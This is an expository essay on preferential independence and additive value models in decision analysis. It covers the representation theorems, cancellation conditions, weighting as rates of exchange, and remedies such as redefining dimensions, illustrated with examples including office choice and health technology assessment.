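# Preferential independence and the choice between additive and non-additive models of preference

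## What preferential independence requires

Preferential independence holds when the features that two options share do not affect which one a person prefers. Suppose someone is choosing between two cars, one with a lower price and the other with better brakes. If they would make the same choice whether both cars were comfortable or both were uncomfortable, their preferences over price and brakes are independent of comfort. Economists were the first to use the condition, in consumer theory, where *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* traces it to Sono (1943) and Leontief (1947). It later became a working assumption of decision analysis, the practice of helping people and organisations choose by building explicit models of what they want.

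Analysts usually score each option on each dimension (each respect in which the options differ), weight the scores and add them up. This additive model can match a person's preferences only if those preferences satisfy preferential independence. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, mention a study for the US Air Force that used such a sum over 134 dimensions to evaluate 43 system concepts. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, an introduction to the measurement of preferences, report that the field accepts preferential independence, or at least a weaker form of it, almost universally, though it is easy to find cases where it is wrong.

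### Preferences before numbers

The theory starts from comparisons and introduces scores later. The comparisons are described by a preference relation ≿, where a ≿ b means that the person finds option a at least as good as option b. When a ≿ b, the person is indifferent if b ≿ a also holds, and strictly prefers a otherwise. The relation must be complete, meaning that at least one of a ≿ b and b ≿ a holds for every pair of options. It must also be transitive, meaning that if a ≿ b and b ≿ c, then a ≿ c.

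A value function V gives each option a number so that V(a) ≥ V(b) exactly when a ≿ b. In *Multiattribute value elicitation*, Morton (2017) shows why transitivity is necessary with the example of someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to hot chocolate, and hot chocolate to tea. A value function for that person would need V(tea) > V(coffee) > V(hot chocolate) > V(tea), which is impossible. If there are finitely many options, completeness and transitivity are also sufficient for a value function to exist.

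At this stage the numbers represent only the order of preference. Smith and Dyer borrow the example of a young doctor who is comparing places to work and gives San Francisco 100, Boston 60, Los Angeles 40, Chicago 15 and Ann Arbor 0. The numbers 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 put the cities in the same order, so they work equally well as a value function, as does any other set that keeps the order. The first set also implies that moving from Boston to San Francisco (40 points) is a bigger improvement than moving from Ann Arbor to Chicago (15 points). The doctor may well believe this, but preferential independence is a condition only on the relation ≿, which does not include judgements about strength of preference.

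### The definition

Suppose that each option is a list of levels (x₁, …, xₙ), one for each of n dimensions, and that the person can compare every combination of levels. Bouyssou, Marchant and colleagues (2015) acknowledge in *Modelling Preferences* that this strong assumption may force people to compare options that look artificial to them, but they think it is tolerable as long as the range of levels is realistic. The definition of preferential independence needs this assumption because it involves changing some levels while keeping the rest fixed.

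Take any group of dimensions. Write an option as (a, c), where a lists its levels on the dimensions in the group and c lists its levels on all the others. The group is preferentially independent of the others if, for all a and b and for all c and d,

(a, c) ≿ (b, c) implies (a, d) ≿ (b, d).

A group of attributes is preferentially independent if, whenever two options have the same levels outside the group, replacing those shared levels with other shared levels never changes the person's preference between them. Keeney (1976), in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*, describes this condition geometrically. The indifference curves over the group, which join combinations that the person finds equally good, stay the same whatever the levels outside it. Keeney also notes that the economist Gorman had called the same property separability, a name still common in economics.

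Preferences are weakly independent if every single dimension passes this test, and preferentially independent if every group of dimensions passes it. With two dimensions the requirements are the same, since the only groups to check are the single dimensions. With three dimensions there are also three pairs to check, and a person's preferences can pass on every single dimension but fail on a pair. With n dimensions there are 2ⁿ − 2 groups to check (leaving out the whole set, which has nothing outside it), or 1,022 when n is ten.

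Bouyssou and Pirlot's example of a consultant choosing one of five offices shows what a person gains from each requirement. One office is better than another on commuting time, access for clients, services and cost, and is the same size. The consultant can eliminate the worse office at once, and this step needs only weak independence. If a better level on one dimension is better whatever the levels on the others, then an option that is at least as good on every dimension is at least as good overall.

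Each remaining office has some advantage over the others, so the consultant has to judge how much of one dimension to trade for a gain on another. Suppose the consultant starts from a small, cheap office with no services and 70% of clients living nearby, and decides that another 8 percentage points would just make up for 5 more minutes of commuting. Full independence, unlike weak independence, guarantees that 8 points would also be the right figure for a large, expensive office with full services. The consultant can then judge trade-offs with "other things being equal" without specifying the levels of those other things.

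Preferential independence requires only that the trade-off between two dimensions stay the same when the levels of the other dimensions change. The trade-off can still depend on the levels of the two dimensions being traded. If the consultant in the same example starts from 78% of clients nearby instead of 70%, the trade-off becomes 10 points for the same 5 minutes, which is consistent with preferential independence. The rate of exchange is constant in the linear model, the special additive model that multiplies each measured level by a fixed weight.

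Cooke (2005), in *Stakeholder Preference Elicitation*, confuses preferential independence with fixed weights on measured levels. In his example, people in a town with a dirty factory want to close it when unemployment is low and pollution is high, but want to keep it open when unemployment is high and pollution is low. Cooke takes this pattern, which he rightly calls reasonable, to contradict the independence axioms of multi-attribute theory, but an additive model can produce it. Let u stand for unemployment and p for pollution, let the value be −u² − p², and suppose that closing the factory adds 2 to u and subtracts 2 from p. If u = 4 and p = 8, staying open is worth −80 and closing is worth −72, so the town closes the factory. If u = 8 and p = 4, staying open is worth −80 and closing is worth −104, so the town keeps it open. The example therefore rules out fixed weights on measured levels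 but is not evidence against preferential independence.

### Reversed rankings and reversed trade-offs

Some violations of preferential independence are obvious, but others do not show up when people are asked about one dimension at a time.

The noticeable kind of violation is a reversal of preference on a single dimension. Bouyssou and Pirlot describe a meal by its main course and its wine. Most gourmets prefer red to white with beef and white to red with fish, so they can't rank the wines without knowing the main course. This violates weak independence, and therefore full independence. The dependence can run in only one direction. A diner who ranks the four meals, from best to worst, as beef with red, beef with white, fish with white, and fish with red prefers beef to fish with either wine, but their preference between wines still depends on the main course.

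A taste for variety has the same effect over time. Someone who prefers pizza to steak may still want steak tomorrow if they eat pizza today, and pizza tomorrow if they eat steak today. In Morton's example, a house buyer welcomes more space at a low price, which leaves money for parties, but at a high price the buyer can't afford to entertain and the extra rooms only mean more cleaning.

A preference can also give way to indifference without reversing. Some schedulers judge a timetable by its least satisfied constraint. Bouyssou and colleagues compare two solutions that both satisfy one constraint to degree 0.6 and satisfy another to degrees 0.5 and 0.7 respectively. Their worst scores are 0.5 and 0.6, so the scheduler prefers the second solution. If the shared 0.6 is lowered to 0.3, both have a worst score of 0.3 and the scheduler is indifferent. This loss of preference is enough to violate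 weak independence, because only a value that the two solutions share has changed.

The less visible failure needs at least three dimensions. Suppose a person choosing a home cares about the size of the garden (x), the closeness of work (y) and the amount of sun (z), measures each from zero upwards, and has preferences that follow

v = x + y + z + 2xz.

More garden is always better, whatever the other levels, and so are a home closer to work and more sun. The ranking on each dimension is therefore stable, so weak independence holds. The last term is an interaction, a contribution that depends on two levels together. Here it makes a garden worth more in a sunny place. We can now compare two homes with the same amount of sun. One has one unit of garden and is far from work (x = 1, y = 0), and the other has no garden and is two units closer (x = 0, y = 2).

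| Shared level of sun | Value of home with x = 1, y = 0 | Value of home with x = 0, y = 2 | Preferred home |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = 0 | 1 | 2 | the one near work |
| z = ½ | 2.5 | 2.5 | neither |
| z = 1 | 4 | 3 | the one with the garden |

The two homes get the same amount of sun, but which one is preferred depends on that amount. One unit of garden is worth 1 + 2z units of closeness, which is one unit when z = 0 and three when z = 1. The pair {x, y} is therefore not independent of z. Similarly, {y, z} is not independent of x. The pair {x, z} is independent of y, because y is a separate term in the formula and adds the same amount to both options.

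So the two dimensions that interact, garden and sun, are as a pair independent of the third, and preferential independence fails in the trade-offs between either of them and the third. A product in the formula does not by itself cause a failure. If the homes differed only in garden and sun, the person would rank them by x + z + 2xz, which gives the same order as (1 + 2x)(1 + 2z), and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum without changing the order. Smith and Dyer have a similar case in three dimensions, where the value of a life is its quality times the square root of its length times a function of consumption. That formula is entirely a product, and the preferences it represents fully satisfy preferential independence. The preferences over homes fail because their formula adds a separate term to a product, and no change of scale can undo a reversal in the order.

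Official guidance does not always distinguish the weak condition from the full one. *Multi-criteria analysis*, a British government manual, recommends asking, for each dimension, whether one can score the options on it without knowing their scores on the others. If the answer is always yes, the manual counts the dimensions as mutually preference independent. The home-buyer above would answer yes for all three dimensions. At any fixed level of sun, for example, value rises in a straight line with the size of the garden, so a scale from 0 for the smallest garden to 100 for the largest would have the same scores in between with or without sun. The buyer would pass the test even though no additive model can reproduce the buyer's preferences. The British Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) has the better definition, which is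 that the trade-off between any two criteria must not depend on the level of a third.

### Correlation and double counting

Preferential independence is different from statistical independence. Two dimensions are statistically independent across a set of options if knowing an option's level on one gives no information about its level on the other. This depends on which options are available, whereas preferential independence depends on the preferences of the person choosing, so either can hold without the other. If a menu offers beef and fish, each with red and with white wine, dish and wine are statistically independent, but the gourmet's preferences still violate preferential independence.

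The manual gives an example of the opposite case, in which scores are correlated but preferences are independent. A pharmaceutical company is deciding which new compounds to develop. Compounds that meet a great medical need also tend to sell well, so scores for medical need and commercial value rise and fall together. To check whether including both would count the same thing twice, the manual suggests asking the company to compare two compounds that have the same development cost and expected financial return and differ only in medical need. If the company prefers the one that meets the greater need, medical need matters to it for some reason besides money, and both dimensions belong in the sum. The company may, for example, see prolonging life as part of its mission, or hope that innovative work will attract good scientists.

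Two criteria can be correlated across the alternatives and still reflect separate concerns. Cooke treats the correlation itself as the danger. He says practitioners often make the mistake of assuming, without checking, that scores are independent across the alternatives, and he warns that if carbon dioxide and sulphur dioxide emissions favour the same alternatives, including both will tend to count something twice. His extreme case is a list with one column for cost in dollars and another for cost in euros. Those columns would count one concern twice on any list of options. But carbon dioxide warms the climate and sulphur dioxide causes acid rain, so someone who minds both harms should count both, however closely the emissions are correlated in the plants under comparison. Adding a plant with a filter that removes only the sulphur would lower the correlation without changing the reasons for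 caring about each gas. Cooke is right that people can rig an exercise by adding criteria that favour the alternative they already want, because restating one advantage five times and weighting each version inflates it.

A check for preferential independence will sometimes expose such duplicates, but it is not guaranteed to. The manual suggests that it will, because anyone scoring the second version will want to look at the scores on the first. But at a given exchange rate, nobody can vary the dollar price while holding the euro price fixed, so the comparisons in the definition cannot arise. If an analyst adds both columns anyway, a ranking by the total still satisfies preferential independence because the total is a sum. The error is in the weights. Cost counts twice as much as the person thinks it should, and halving the weight on each column would correct this.

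## Why an additive model depends on independence

An additive model gives an option with levels (x₁, …, xₙ) the value

V = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ),

where each function vᵢ depends on one dimension only and can have any shape. Preferences that follow such a sum always satisfy preferential independence. Take any group of dimensions, and let A be the sum of the terms inside the group and C the sum of the terms outside it. For two options that share the levels c,

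(a, c) ≿ (b, c) exactly when A(a) + C(c) ≥ A(b) + C(c), that is, when A(a) ≥ A(b).

The common term C(c) cancels from both sides, so replacing c with any other shared levels d doesn't change the comparison. No choice of functions can therefore fit the home-buyer whose preference between garden and closeness flips with the amount of sun.

The converse is harder to prove, because the proof has to construct numbers from comparisons alone. In *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960), Debreu proved it for continuous preferences over dimensions without gaps. In 1971 David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky published a version with weaker, algebraic conditions in *Foundations of Measurement*. As Bouyssou and Pirlot state it, the theorem covers complete and transitive preferences when at least three dimensions matter. A dimension matters if changing its level alone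 makes a difference to the person in at least one case. If a condition called restricted solvability also holds on every dimension, the preferences have an additive model exactly when they satisfy preferential independence and the Archimedean condition. Solvability and the Archimedean condition are easiest to understand from how the proof builds the functions.

### Building the functions from trade-offs

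The consultant choosing an office has already supplied the first two steps: for a commute of 25 minutes instead of 20, a rise from 70% to 78% of clients nearby is just enough, and so is a rise from 78% to 88%. If an additive model exists, with v for commuting time and w for client access, these answers mean that

w(78) − w(70) = v(20) − v(25) and w(88) − w(78) = v(20) − v(25).

The steps from 70% to 78% and from 78% to 88% therefore have equal value. Let v(25) = 0 and w(70) = 0, and let the five-minute saving be worth 1. Then w is 0, 1 and 2 at 70%, 78% and 88%. Levels spaced this way form a standard sequence. Bouyssou and Pirlot compare the procedure to measuring a length by laying copies of a rod end to end, and here the five-minute saving is the rod.

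The step from 70% to 78% can now serve as a unit for measuring the value of commuting time. If the consultant finds 13 minutes with 70% exactly as good as 20 minutes with 78%, then going from 20 to 13 minutes is worth one unit, so v(13) = 2. Smaller units give finer measurements, and in the limit they determine both functions at every level.

This procedure needs exact matches. Restricted solvability guarantees a match only under certain conditions. If one level of client access makes an office worse than a given alternative and another level makes it better, some level makes the two equally good. Restricted solvability tends to fail on dimensions with only a few levels, such as the three grades of service in the consultant's table. It can hold even when no gain on one dimension could make up for a loss on another, because it requires a match only when some levels make an option worse than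 the alternative and others make it better. Bouyssou and Pirlot imagine a firm that could invest in software or in the cocaine market, where perhaps no profit could make up for the damage to the firm's image.

The Archimedean condition requires a standard sequence between two fixed levels to have finitely many steps. Without it, the consultant might take step after step of equal value and never reach 100% of clients nearby, so w(100) would have to be larger than every number.

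Independence cannot replace these side conditions. Suppose someone always takes the office with the shorter commute and looks at cost only to break ties. When two offices have the same level on one dimension, that level never affects this person's choice between them, so independence holds. But the person is never indifferent between two different offices, so there are no exact matches and no standard sequences. If both dimensions vary continuously, no value function, additive or not, can represent these preferences.

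Krantz and his co-authors showed that their conditions hold whenever Debreu's do, but Debreu had also shown that the resulting functions are continuous. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, added the missing proof of continuity, which made Krantz's algebraic theorem more general than Debreu's. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* shows that with independence, solvability on three dimensions is enough for an additive representation, so the remaining dimensions can have just a few separate levels.

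The functions are unique except for three choices that the consultant's answers left open: the zero point for commuting time, the zero point for client access, and the size of the unit. Any other additive model of the same preferences therefore uses functions αvᵢ + βᵢ, with a separate constant βᵢ for each dimension and a single positive α shared by all dimensions. Doubling v while leaving w unchanged would alter the trade-offs and misrepresent the consultant's preferences.

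### Why two dimensions need an extra condition

With only two dimensions, the construction can give two options the same total even though nothing assumed so far implies that the consultant is indifferent between them. Write t₀, t₁, t₂ for commutes of 25, 20 and 13 minutes, and c₀, c₁, c₂ for client access of 70%, 78% and 88%. According to the consultant's answers, (t₂, c₀), (t₁, c₁) and (t₀, c₂) are equally good, and each has a total of 2. The model also gives (t₂, c₁) and (t₁, c₂) the same total, 3, but the consultant has never compared those two.

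The Thomsen condition fills the gap. Writing ~ for indifference, it requires that for any levels,

if (t₂, c₀) ~ (t₀, c₂) and (t₀, c₁) ~ (t₁, c₀), then (t₂, c₁) ~ (t₁, c₂).

The Thomsen condition takes its name from a geometric theorem by G. Thomsen, which Debreu used in his proof. The theorem concerns three families of curves in a plane, which here are the vertical lines, the horizontal lines and the indifference curves. When the condition holds, one can stretch the two axes until the indifference curves become parallel straight lines. An additive model does this by replacing each level with its value.

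The Thomsen condition deals only with indifference. The corresponding condition for preference is double cancellation:

if (a₃, b₁) ≿ (a₁, b₃) and (a₁, b₂) ≿ (a₂, b₁), then (a₃, b₂) ≿ (a₂, b₃).

Every additive model satisfies this condition. Adding the inequalities for the first two comparisons puts the values of a₁ and b₁ on both sides, and cancelling them leaves the inequality for the third. The following table ranks nine options from 1 (worst) to 9 (best) in a way that violates the condition.

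| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| a₂ | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| a₃ | 5 | 7 | 9 |

The ranks rise along every row and down every column, so the order of the a levels does not depend on b, and the order of the b levels does not depend on a. With two dimensions, independence requires only this. But (a₃, b₁) beats (a₁, b₃), with ranks of 5 and 4, and (a₁, b₂) beats (a₂, b₁), with ranks of 3 and 2. In any additive model, (a₃, b₂) would then have to beat (a₂, b₃), but its rank in the table is 7 and the rank of (a₂, b₃) is 8. The Thomsen condition does not rule this table out because the table has no ties.

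There are 42 ways to rank nine options in a three-by-three table so that the ranks rise along every row and down every column. An additive model can reproduce 36 of them, and the other six violate double cancellation.

### What a third dimension adds

Full independence over three dimensions makes the Thomsen condition unnecessary. Suppose the consultant also cares about cost, and choose two costs, k₀ and the lower k₁, so that the saving is worth exactly one step of client access. One step of client access is worth one step of commuting time, so the saving is worth that too. The missing comparison then follows from three swaps:

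(t₂, c₁, k₀) ~ (t₂, c₀, k₁), exchanging client access for a lower cost;

(t₂, c₀, k₁) ~ (t₀, c₂, k₁), exchanging commuting time for client access;

(t₀, c₂, k₁) ~ (t₁, c₂, k₀), exchanging the lower cost for commuting time.

The first and last options have the same cost, so (t₂, c₁) ~ (t₁, c₂). The consultant has already accepted the trade-off in each swap at some level of the remaining dimension. Because the two dimensions being traded are independent of the remaining one, the trade-off also holds at the level needed here.

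Weak independence would not support these swaps, because it applies only to single dimensions, not to pairs. Li, Tsetlin and Wang (2026), in *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action*, confirmed this with Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. They constructed preferences over three dimensions in which each dimension is independent on its own but double cancellation fails. Their version of the representation theorem assumes the cancellation condition, which they prove is equivalent to an independence condition on groups of dimensions.

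In their abstract, Li and colleagues also describe a second model as satisfying the other axioms but failing the cancellation condition. This can't be right, because the model has an additive representation and they prove that every additive representation satisfies cancellation. In their checked proof, they show only that the model has no arbitrarily fine standard sequences.

The third dimension also gives the side conditions observable consequences. Wakker warns that a condition such as continuity can seem purely technical on its own but conflict with observations when combined with other conditions. Suppose a person ranks nine options as in the table while a third dimension stays at one level. The answers are compatible with independence, and also with solvability, which may hold because of levels the person wasn't asked about. But if all three dimensions matter, the theorem's conditions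 together imply double cancellation, which the answers violate. At least one of these conditions must therefore be false, though the answers don't show which.

### Fewer groups to check

The theorem assumes independence for every group of dimensions, but an analyst does not have to check them all. Keeney describes a result, proved by Gorman in 1968, by which the independence of some groups implies that of others. Suppose two groups overlap, neither contains the other, and each is preferentially independent of the dimensions outside it. Then the same is true of their union, their intersection, the part of each that lies outside the other, and those two parts taken together.

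An analyst can therefore list the dimensions and check only neighbouring pairs, starting with the first and second, then the second and third. If all these pairs are independent, so is every other group. Ten dimensions require nine checks instead of 1,022.

The central step resembles the three swaps. Suppose that commuting time and client access are independent of cost, and that client access and cost are independent of commuting time. Suppose also that at client access c₀ the consultant would exchange one step of commuting time for the lower cost, so that (t₁, c₀, k₀) ~ (t₀, c₀, k₁). Choose c₁ so that one step of commuting time is also worth the move from c₀ to c₁. That move is then worth as much as the lower cost, and at c₁ we have

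(t₁, c₁, k₀) ~ (t₁, c₀, k₁) ~ (t₀, c₁, k₁).

The exchange between commuting time and cost is therefore still even at c₁, although nobody assumed that this pair was independent of client access. The full proof extends the argument to all levels.

So when three dimensions matter, the side conditions hold, and one pair fails to be preferentially independent of the third dimension, at least one other pair must fail too. The home-buyer's preferences fit this pattern, since two of the three pairs fail.

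Keeney, who proved a similar theorem for choices between gambles, points out that larger groups are sometimes easier to judge than pairs. If the outcomes form a grid, with years as columns and features such as cost and pollution as rows, a person may find it natural to consider a whole row or a whole column. Any row overlaps any column, so the theorem applies to them. However, it requires the strict form of independence, under which changing the shared levels can neither reverse a preference nor turn it into indifference. *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) gives examples in which Gorman's theorem fails for groups that are separable only in a non-strict sense.

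### Finite sets of options

Many real decisions involve only a few options and a few levels on each dimension. Exact matches are then rare, so standard sequences are not available, and neither independence nor double cancellation is enough to guarantee an additive model.

The general condition compares two lists of m options. Suppose that on every dimension, each level appears equally often in both lists, though in different combinations. In an additive model, the two lists then have the same total value. So if we pair each option in the first list with a different option in the second, the person can't find every option in the first list at least as good as its partner and at least one strictly better. The three-by-three table violates this condition with m = 3. The options (a₃, b₁), (a₁, b₂) and (a₂, b₃) use the same levels as (a₁, b₃), (a₂, b₁) and (a₃, b₂), but each ranks above its partner.

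A complete preference over a finite set has an additive model exactly when this condition holds for every m. Wakker credits the result to Scott and to Tversky, who both published in 1964. Checking the condition up to some fixed m is not enough for all finite sets. Bouyssou and Pirlot report that, for every m, some preferences over a finite set satisfy the condition for m but not for m + 1.

For a particular set, however, a computer can settle the question directly. Each stated preference becomes a linear inequality between the unknown values, and each indifference becomes an equation. Linear programming, a standard method for such systems, determines whether any values satisfy them all.

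Even when they do, the values may be far from unique. In an example by Bouyssou and Pirlot, one dimension has levels a, b and c, the other has levels d and e, and the order from best to worst is ad, bd, ae, cd, be, ce. If d is worth 3 and e is worth 0.5, a sum gives this order whether a, b and c are worth 3, 1 and 0 or 3, 2 and 0. So the order does not even determine whether the step from c to b is worth more or less than the step from b to a.

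### Curved functions and a taste for balance

A linear model can't capture every preference that an additive model can. For example, if three options score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two dimensions where more is better, a linear model with weights p and 1 − p gives them overall scores of p, 1 − p and 0.45. One of the first two always scores at least 0.5, so no linear model can choose the third.

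If we add the square roots of the levels instead of the levels themselves, each extreme option scores 1 and the balanced option scores 2√0.45, or about 1.34, so the balanced option now ranks first. On each dimension, the first 0.45 contributes 0.67 and the remaining 0.55 contributes 0.33, so moderate levels on both dimensions add up to more than a full level on one. This model is still a sum with one function per dimension, and it satisfies preferential independence.

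A preference for balance may therefore mean only that improvements on each dimension matter less as the level rises, so it is not by itself evidence of an interaction. Judging options by their worst score also favours balance but violates independence, as the scheduler's timetables showed. To tell the two apart, one has to change a level that the options share.

### Products that order options as sums do

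A product of positive terms, one per dimension, orders options exactly as the sum of the logarithms does:

w₁(x₁) × … × wₙ(xₙ) is larger exactly when log w₁(x₁) + … + log wₙ(xₙ) is larger.

Taking the exponential of any additive model turns it into a product. If the numbers represent only an order of preference, the sum and the product are two ways of writing the same model. This equivalence requires every factor in the product to be positive. If a life's value is its quality times a function of its length, for example, length makes no difference at zero quality, so the preference for longer life disappears and independence fails.

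The equivalence affects how the functions can be assessed in practice. In Smith and Dyer's product formula for the value of a life, suppose quality runs from 0.2 to 1. A person with these preferences who starts from 50 years would give up 40 of them to raise quality from 0.2 to about 0.447, or to raise it from 0.447 to 1. The two steps form a standard sequence, so 0.447 is the midpoint of quality in the additive model, as the logarithm implies.

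But if an analyst asks which level gives half the improvement from 0.2 to 1, this person will answer 0.6. That answer describes strength of preference and suggests a linear function, but the additive model needs a logarithmic one. An analyst who builds all the functions from such answers and adds them can rank lives wrongly, even though the person's preferences satisfy independence.

### Weights as rates of exchange

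Analysts usually rescale each function so that it runs from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best, and write the model as

V = λ₁v₁(x₁) + … + λₙvₙ(xₙ),

with positive weights λᵢ that add up to 1. The weight λᵢ is the value of going from worst to best on dimension i, as a share of the value of doing so on every dimension. With smooth functions, a small unit of dimension i is worth λᵢvᵢ′(xᵢ) / λⱼvⱼ′(xⱼ) units of dimension j, where the dash marks the slope. Weights thus express rates of exchange, and they depend on the ranges the analyst has chosen.

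Bouyssou and Pirlot's consultant would pay about $250 more a month for another 250 square feet. Suppose this rate of $1 per square foot holds throughout and only cost and size matter. If rents on the shortlist run from $1,500 to $1,900 and sizes from 500 to 950 square feet, the full range of cost is worth $400 and that of size $450. Cost then gets a weight of 400/850, or 47%. If the highest rent is $2,400 instead, the weight of cost rises to 900/1,350, or 67%, even though the consultant would still pay $1 per square foot.

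Bouyssou and Pirlot call it a common but critical mistake to find weights by asking which dimension is more important. A consultant who considers cost and size equally important in general would presumably say so for either range. But equal weights imply a price of 89 cents per square foot with the first range and $2 with the second. It is better to ask how much of one dimension the person would give up for a stated gain on another.

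### An argument that only one aggregation is valid

In the representation theorem, the additive form follows from facts about one person's preferences. Wolfert (2026) claims instead, in *Unique Preference Aggregation in Design and Decision Making*, that only one form of aggregation is valid, whoever is choosing. His procedure rescales the scores on each criterion to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the available options, then multiplies them by importance weights and adds them.

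Wolfert starts from four axioms based on earlier work by Barzilai. The first is that only differences between preference scores are meaningful, so changing the zero point or unit does not matter. The second requires comparable units across criteria, and the third requires a common zero point. The fourth is that equivalent information never leads to conflicting rankings.

Besides requiring a common zero point, Wolfert's third axiom states that linear aggregation is then valid and that multiplicative, logarithmic and other non-linear forms are not meaningful. He therefore assumes the linear form, which the other axioms do not imply. He argues that non-linear operations distort the ratios between differences in preference. But the home-buyer's formula, x + y + z + 2xz, preserves these ratios on every dimension, since a step twice as large is always worth twice as much when the other levels are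 fixed. Yet no additive model gives the same ranking. To exclude such cases, Wolfert would need preferential independence or a stronger condition, and he offers no test of whether a person's preferences satisfy it.

Wolfert also derives the weighted mean as the number that minimises the weighted sum of squared distances from an option's scores. This gives no independent support for using the weighted mean, because minimising the weighted sum of absolute distances instead would give a weighted median. He says that the squared distances have no meaning as preferences and are only a mathematical device.

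One of his objections to ordinary weighted averages concerns a real mistake, which is keeping the same weights when the units change. Job A scores 15 for growth and pays €50,000, job B scores 20 and pays €45,000, and the weights are 0.6 for growth and 0.4 for salary. Averaging the raw figures favours A with salaries in euros and B with salaries in thousands of euros. A weight on raw figures is a rate of exchange per unit, so switching to thousands of euros should multiply the salary weight by 1,000, which keeps the ranking the same.

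Wolfert's rescaling removes the dependence on units but makes the rates of exchange depend on the list of options. With only two jobs, the rescaled scores on each criterion are always 1 and −1, however large or small the difference. Job B wins by 0.2 to −0.2, and would win by the same margin if job A paid €500,000. Suppose a job C scores 5 for growth and pays €44,000, which is worse than both A and B on both criteria. Adding it to the list reverses the ranking of A and B, because the same procedure then gives A about 0.72 and B about 0.44.

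## The case for redefining the dimensions and keeping the sum

If a person's preferences violate independence on one list of dimensions, no sum over that list can represent them, but a sum over a different list may. In *Analysis of Preference Dependencies among Objectives* (1981), Keeney therefore advises analysts to find out why the dependence exists before they use a more complicated model. They can then divide the dimensions into components or transform them into a new set with less dependence. Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards take a similar view in their textbook *Decision Analysis and Behavioral Research* (1986). According to Bouyssou and Pirlot, many authors have argued that failures of independence almost always come from poorly structured dimensions.

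### Finding the reason for a dependence

The home-buyer with the value function x + y + z + 2xz is a convenient case. An analyst notices that this buyer will give up more closeness to work (y) for a garden (x) when there is more sun (z), and asks why. Suppose the buyer answers that they want to grow vegetables, which need sun. Then the buyer cares about something that is missing from the list, the harvest. If the harvest h equals garden times sun, the value of a home is

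v = x + y + z + 2h,

which is a sum over four dimensions.

The analyst now has to test again, varying the sun while the harvest stays the same. One way is to describe homes whose leases forbid planting, so that h = 0 however sunny the garden is. If a unit of garden is worth one unit of closeness in all these homes, adding the harvest has removed the dependence. If the garden is still worth more in the sun, the buyer has another reason, such as wanting to sit outside, and the analyst should look for that too.

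The analyst can also merge garden and sun into a single dimension, outdoor space, with the score g = x + z + 2xz. The value of a home is then g + y. Merging works even if nobody can explain the interaction, but the buyer must judge every combination of garden and sun as a whole. Merging also leaves only two dimensions, so the analyst has to check double cancellation as well as independence.

Dependence can also arise because people list means instead of the ends they serve. *Value focused thinking a chapter by chapter summary* outlines the approach Keeney later built on this distinction. For example, a car buyer might score brakes, airbags and price. Suppose the yearly chance of a crash is 1% with good brakes and 2% with poor ones, and an extra airbag lowers the chance of serious injury in a crash from 30% to 20%. The airbag then prevents one serious injury per 1,000 car-years with good brakes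 and two with poor ones. A buyer who cares only about injuries and money should pay about twice as much for it in the car with poor brakes, so the trade-off between airbags and price depends on the brakes.

The buyer can keep an additive model by replacing brakes and airbags with the yearly risk of serious injury, provided that the buyer would pay the same for each reduction of one in 1,000. The effects of brakes and airbags still multiply, but they now do so in the calculation of injury risk, which engineers can estimate. Listing airbags as well as injury risk would bring the problem back, because an airbag that matters only for safety has no value once the risk is fixed.

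Buyers often get a specification sheet before they have thought about their objectives. *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models* explores a procedure for this situation. The buyer starts from the attributes on the sheet, identifies her objectives, builds a model that predicts how well each option meets them, and states her preferences over the objectives.

Missing objectives may be common. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) cite work by Nutt, who found that firms often use too few criteria to evaluate strategic alternatives and that a wider set leads to better decisions. In Morton's example of the buyer who wants more space only if the house is cheap enough to leave money for parties, the list of objectives includes space and price but neither entertaining nor housework. If those two replace space, the buyer can say how much a party is worth and how unpleasant an hour of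 cleaning is, whatever the house costs.

### A preference for variety

For the diner who prefers pizza to steak but wants a different meal each day, Bouyssou and Pirlot mention the standard remedy of modeling the preference for variety explicitly. If each pizza earns 1 point, each steak 0, and two different meals a bonus of 2, then the scores match the diner's preferences: 3 for pizza and steak in either order, 2 for pizza on both days, and 0 for steak on both days.

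This fit is no evidence that the new dimensions are right, because an analyst can reproduce any ranking of the four menus with one number for pizza today, one for pizza tomorrow and one for variety. The diner also can't compare varied and unvaried menus that contain the same meals, because the meals determine whether a menu is varied. The variety bonus is therefore an interaction term between today's meal and tomorrow's.

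Redefining the dimensions is more substantive for a longer plan. For a week of dinners, the dimensions could be the average appeal of the dishes and the number of different dishes. These can largely vary separately, so the diner can say how much appeal to give up for one more distinct dish, and the analyst can check whether the answer is the same for dull menus and delicious ones.

### Severity and health gain

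Health agencies use health technology assessment (HTA) to help decide which treatments to fund, and many want to give priority to people with severe diseases. Some do this by adding a score for severity to a score for health gain. Marsh, Thokala and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating MCDA into HTA*, call this perhaps the most prevalent example of preferential dependence in HTA.

Health gain is itself often a merged dimension. Its usual unit is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which multiplies length of life by quality, so two years at half of full quality count as one QALY. Morton explains that the two should not be added because a life extension of zero length has no value, however good the health state, but in a sum the quality score would still add value.

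Adding severity to health gain leads to the same mistake. In the example below, severity runs from 0 to 100, health gain scores 20 points per QALY up to 100, and the two have equal weight. The last column instead shows the QALYs multiplied by 1.7 for the severe disease and by 1 for the mild one.

| Treatment | Severity score | QALYs gained | Average of the two scores | QALYs weighted by severity |
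|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0.1 | 46 | 0.17 |
| B | 30 | 2 | 35 | 2 |
| C | 90 | 1.5 | 60 | 2.55 |

Treatment A gives patients the equivalent of about five weeks in full health, and B gives them two years, yet A has the higher average. Even if A did nothing, it would score 45 and still beat B. Multiplying puts A far behind. It also ranks C above B, although C produces a smaller gain, so it preserves the priority for severe disease.

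Reducing the weight on severity shrinks the problem but does not remove it. With a weight of only 10%, a useless drug for a disease of maximum severity scores 10, while a drug that gains half a QALY for patients with the mildest disease scores 9.

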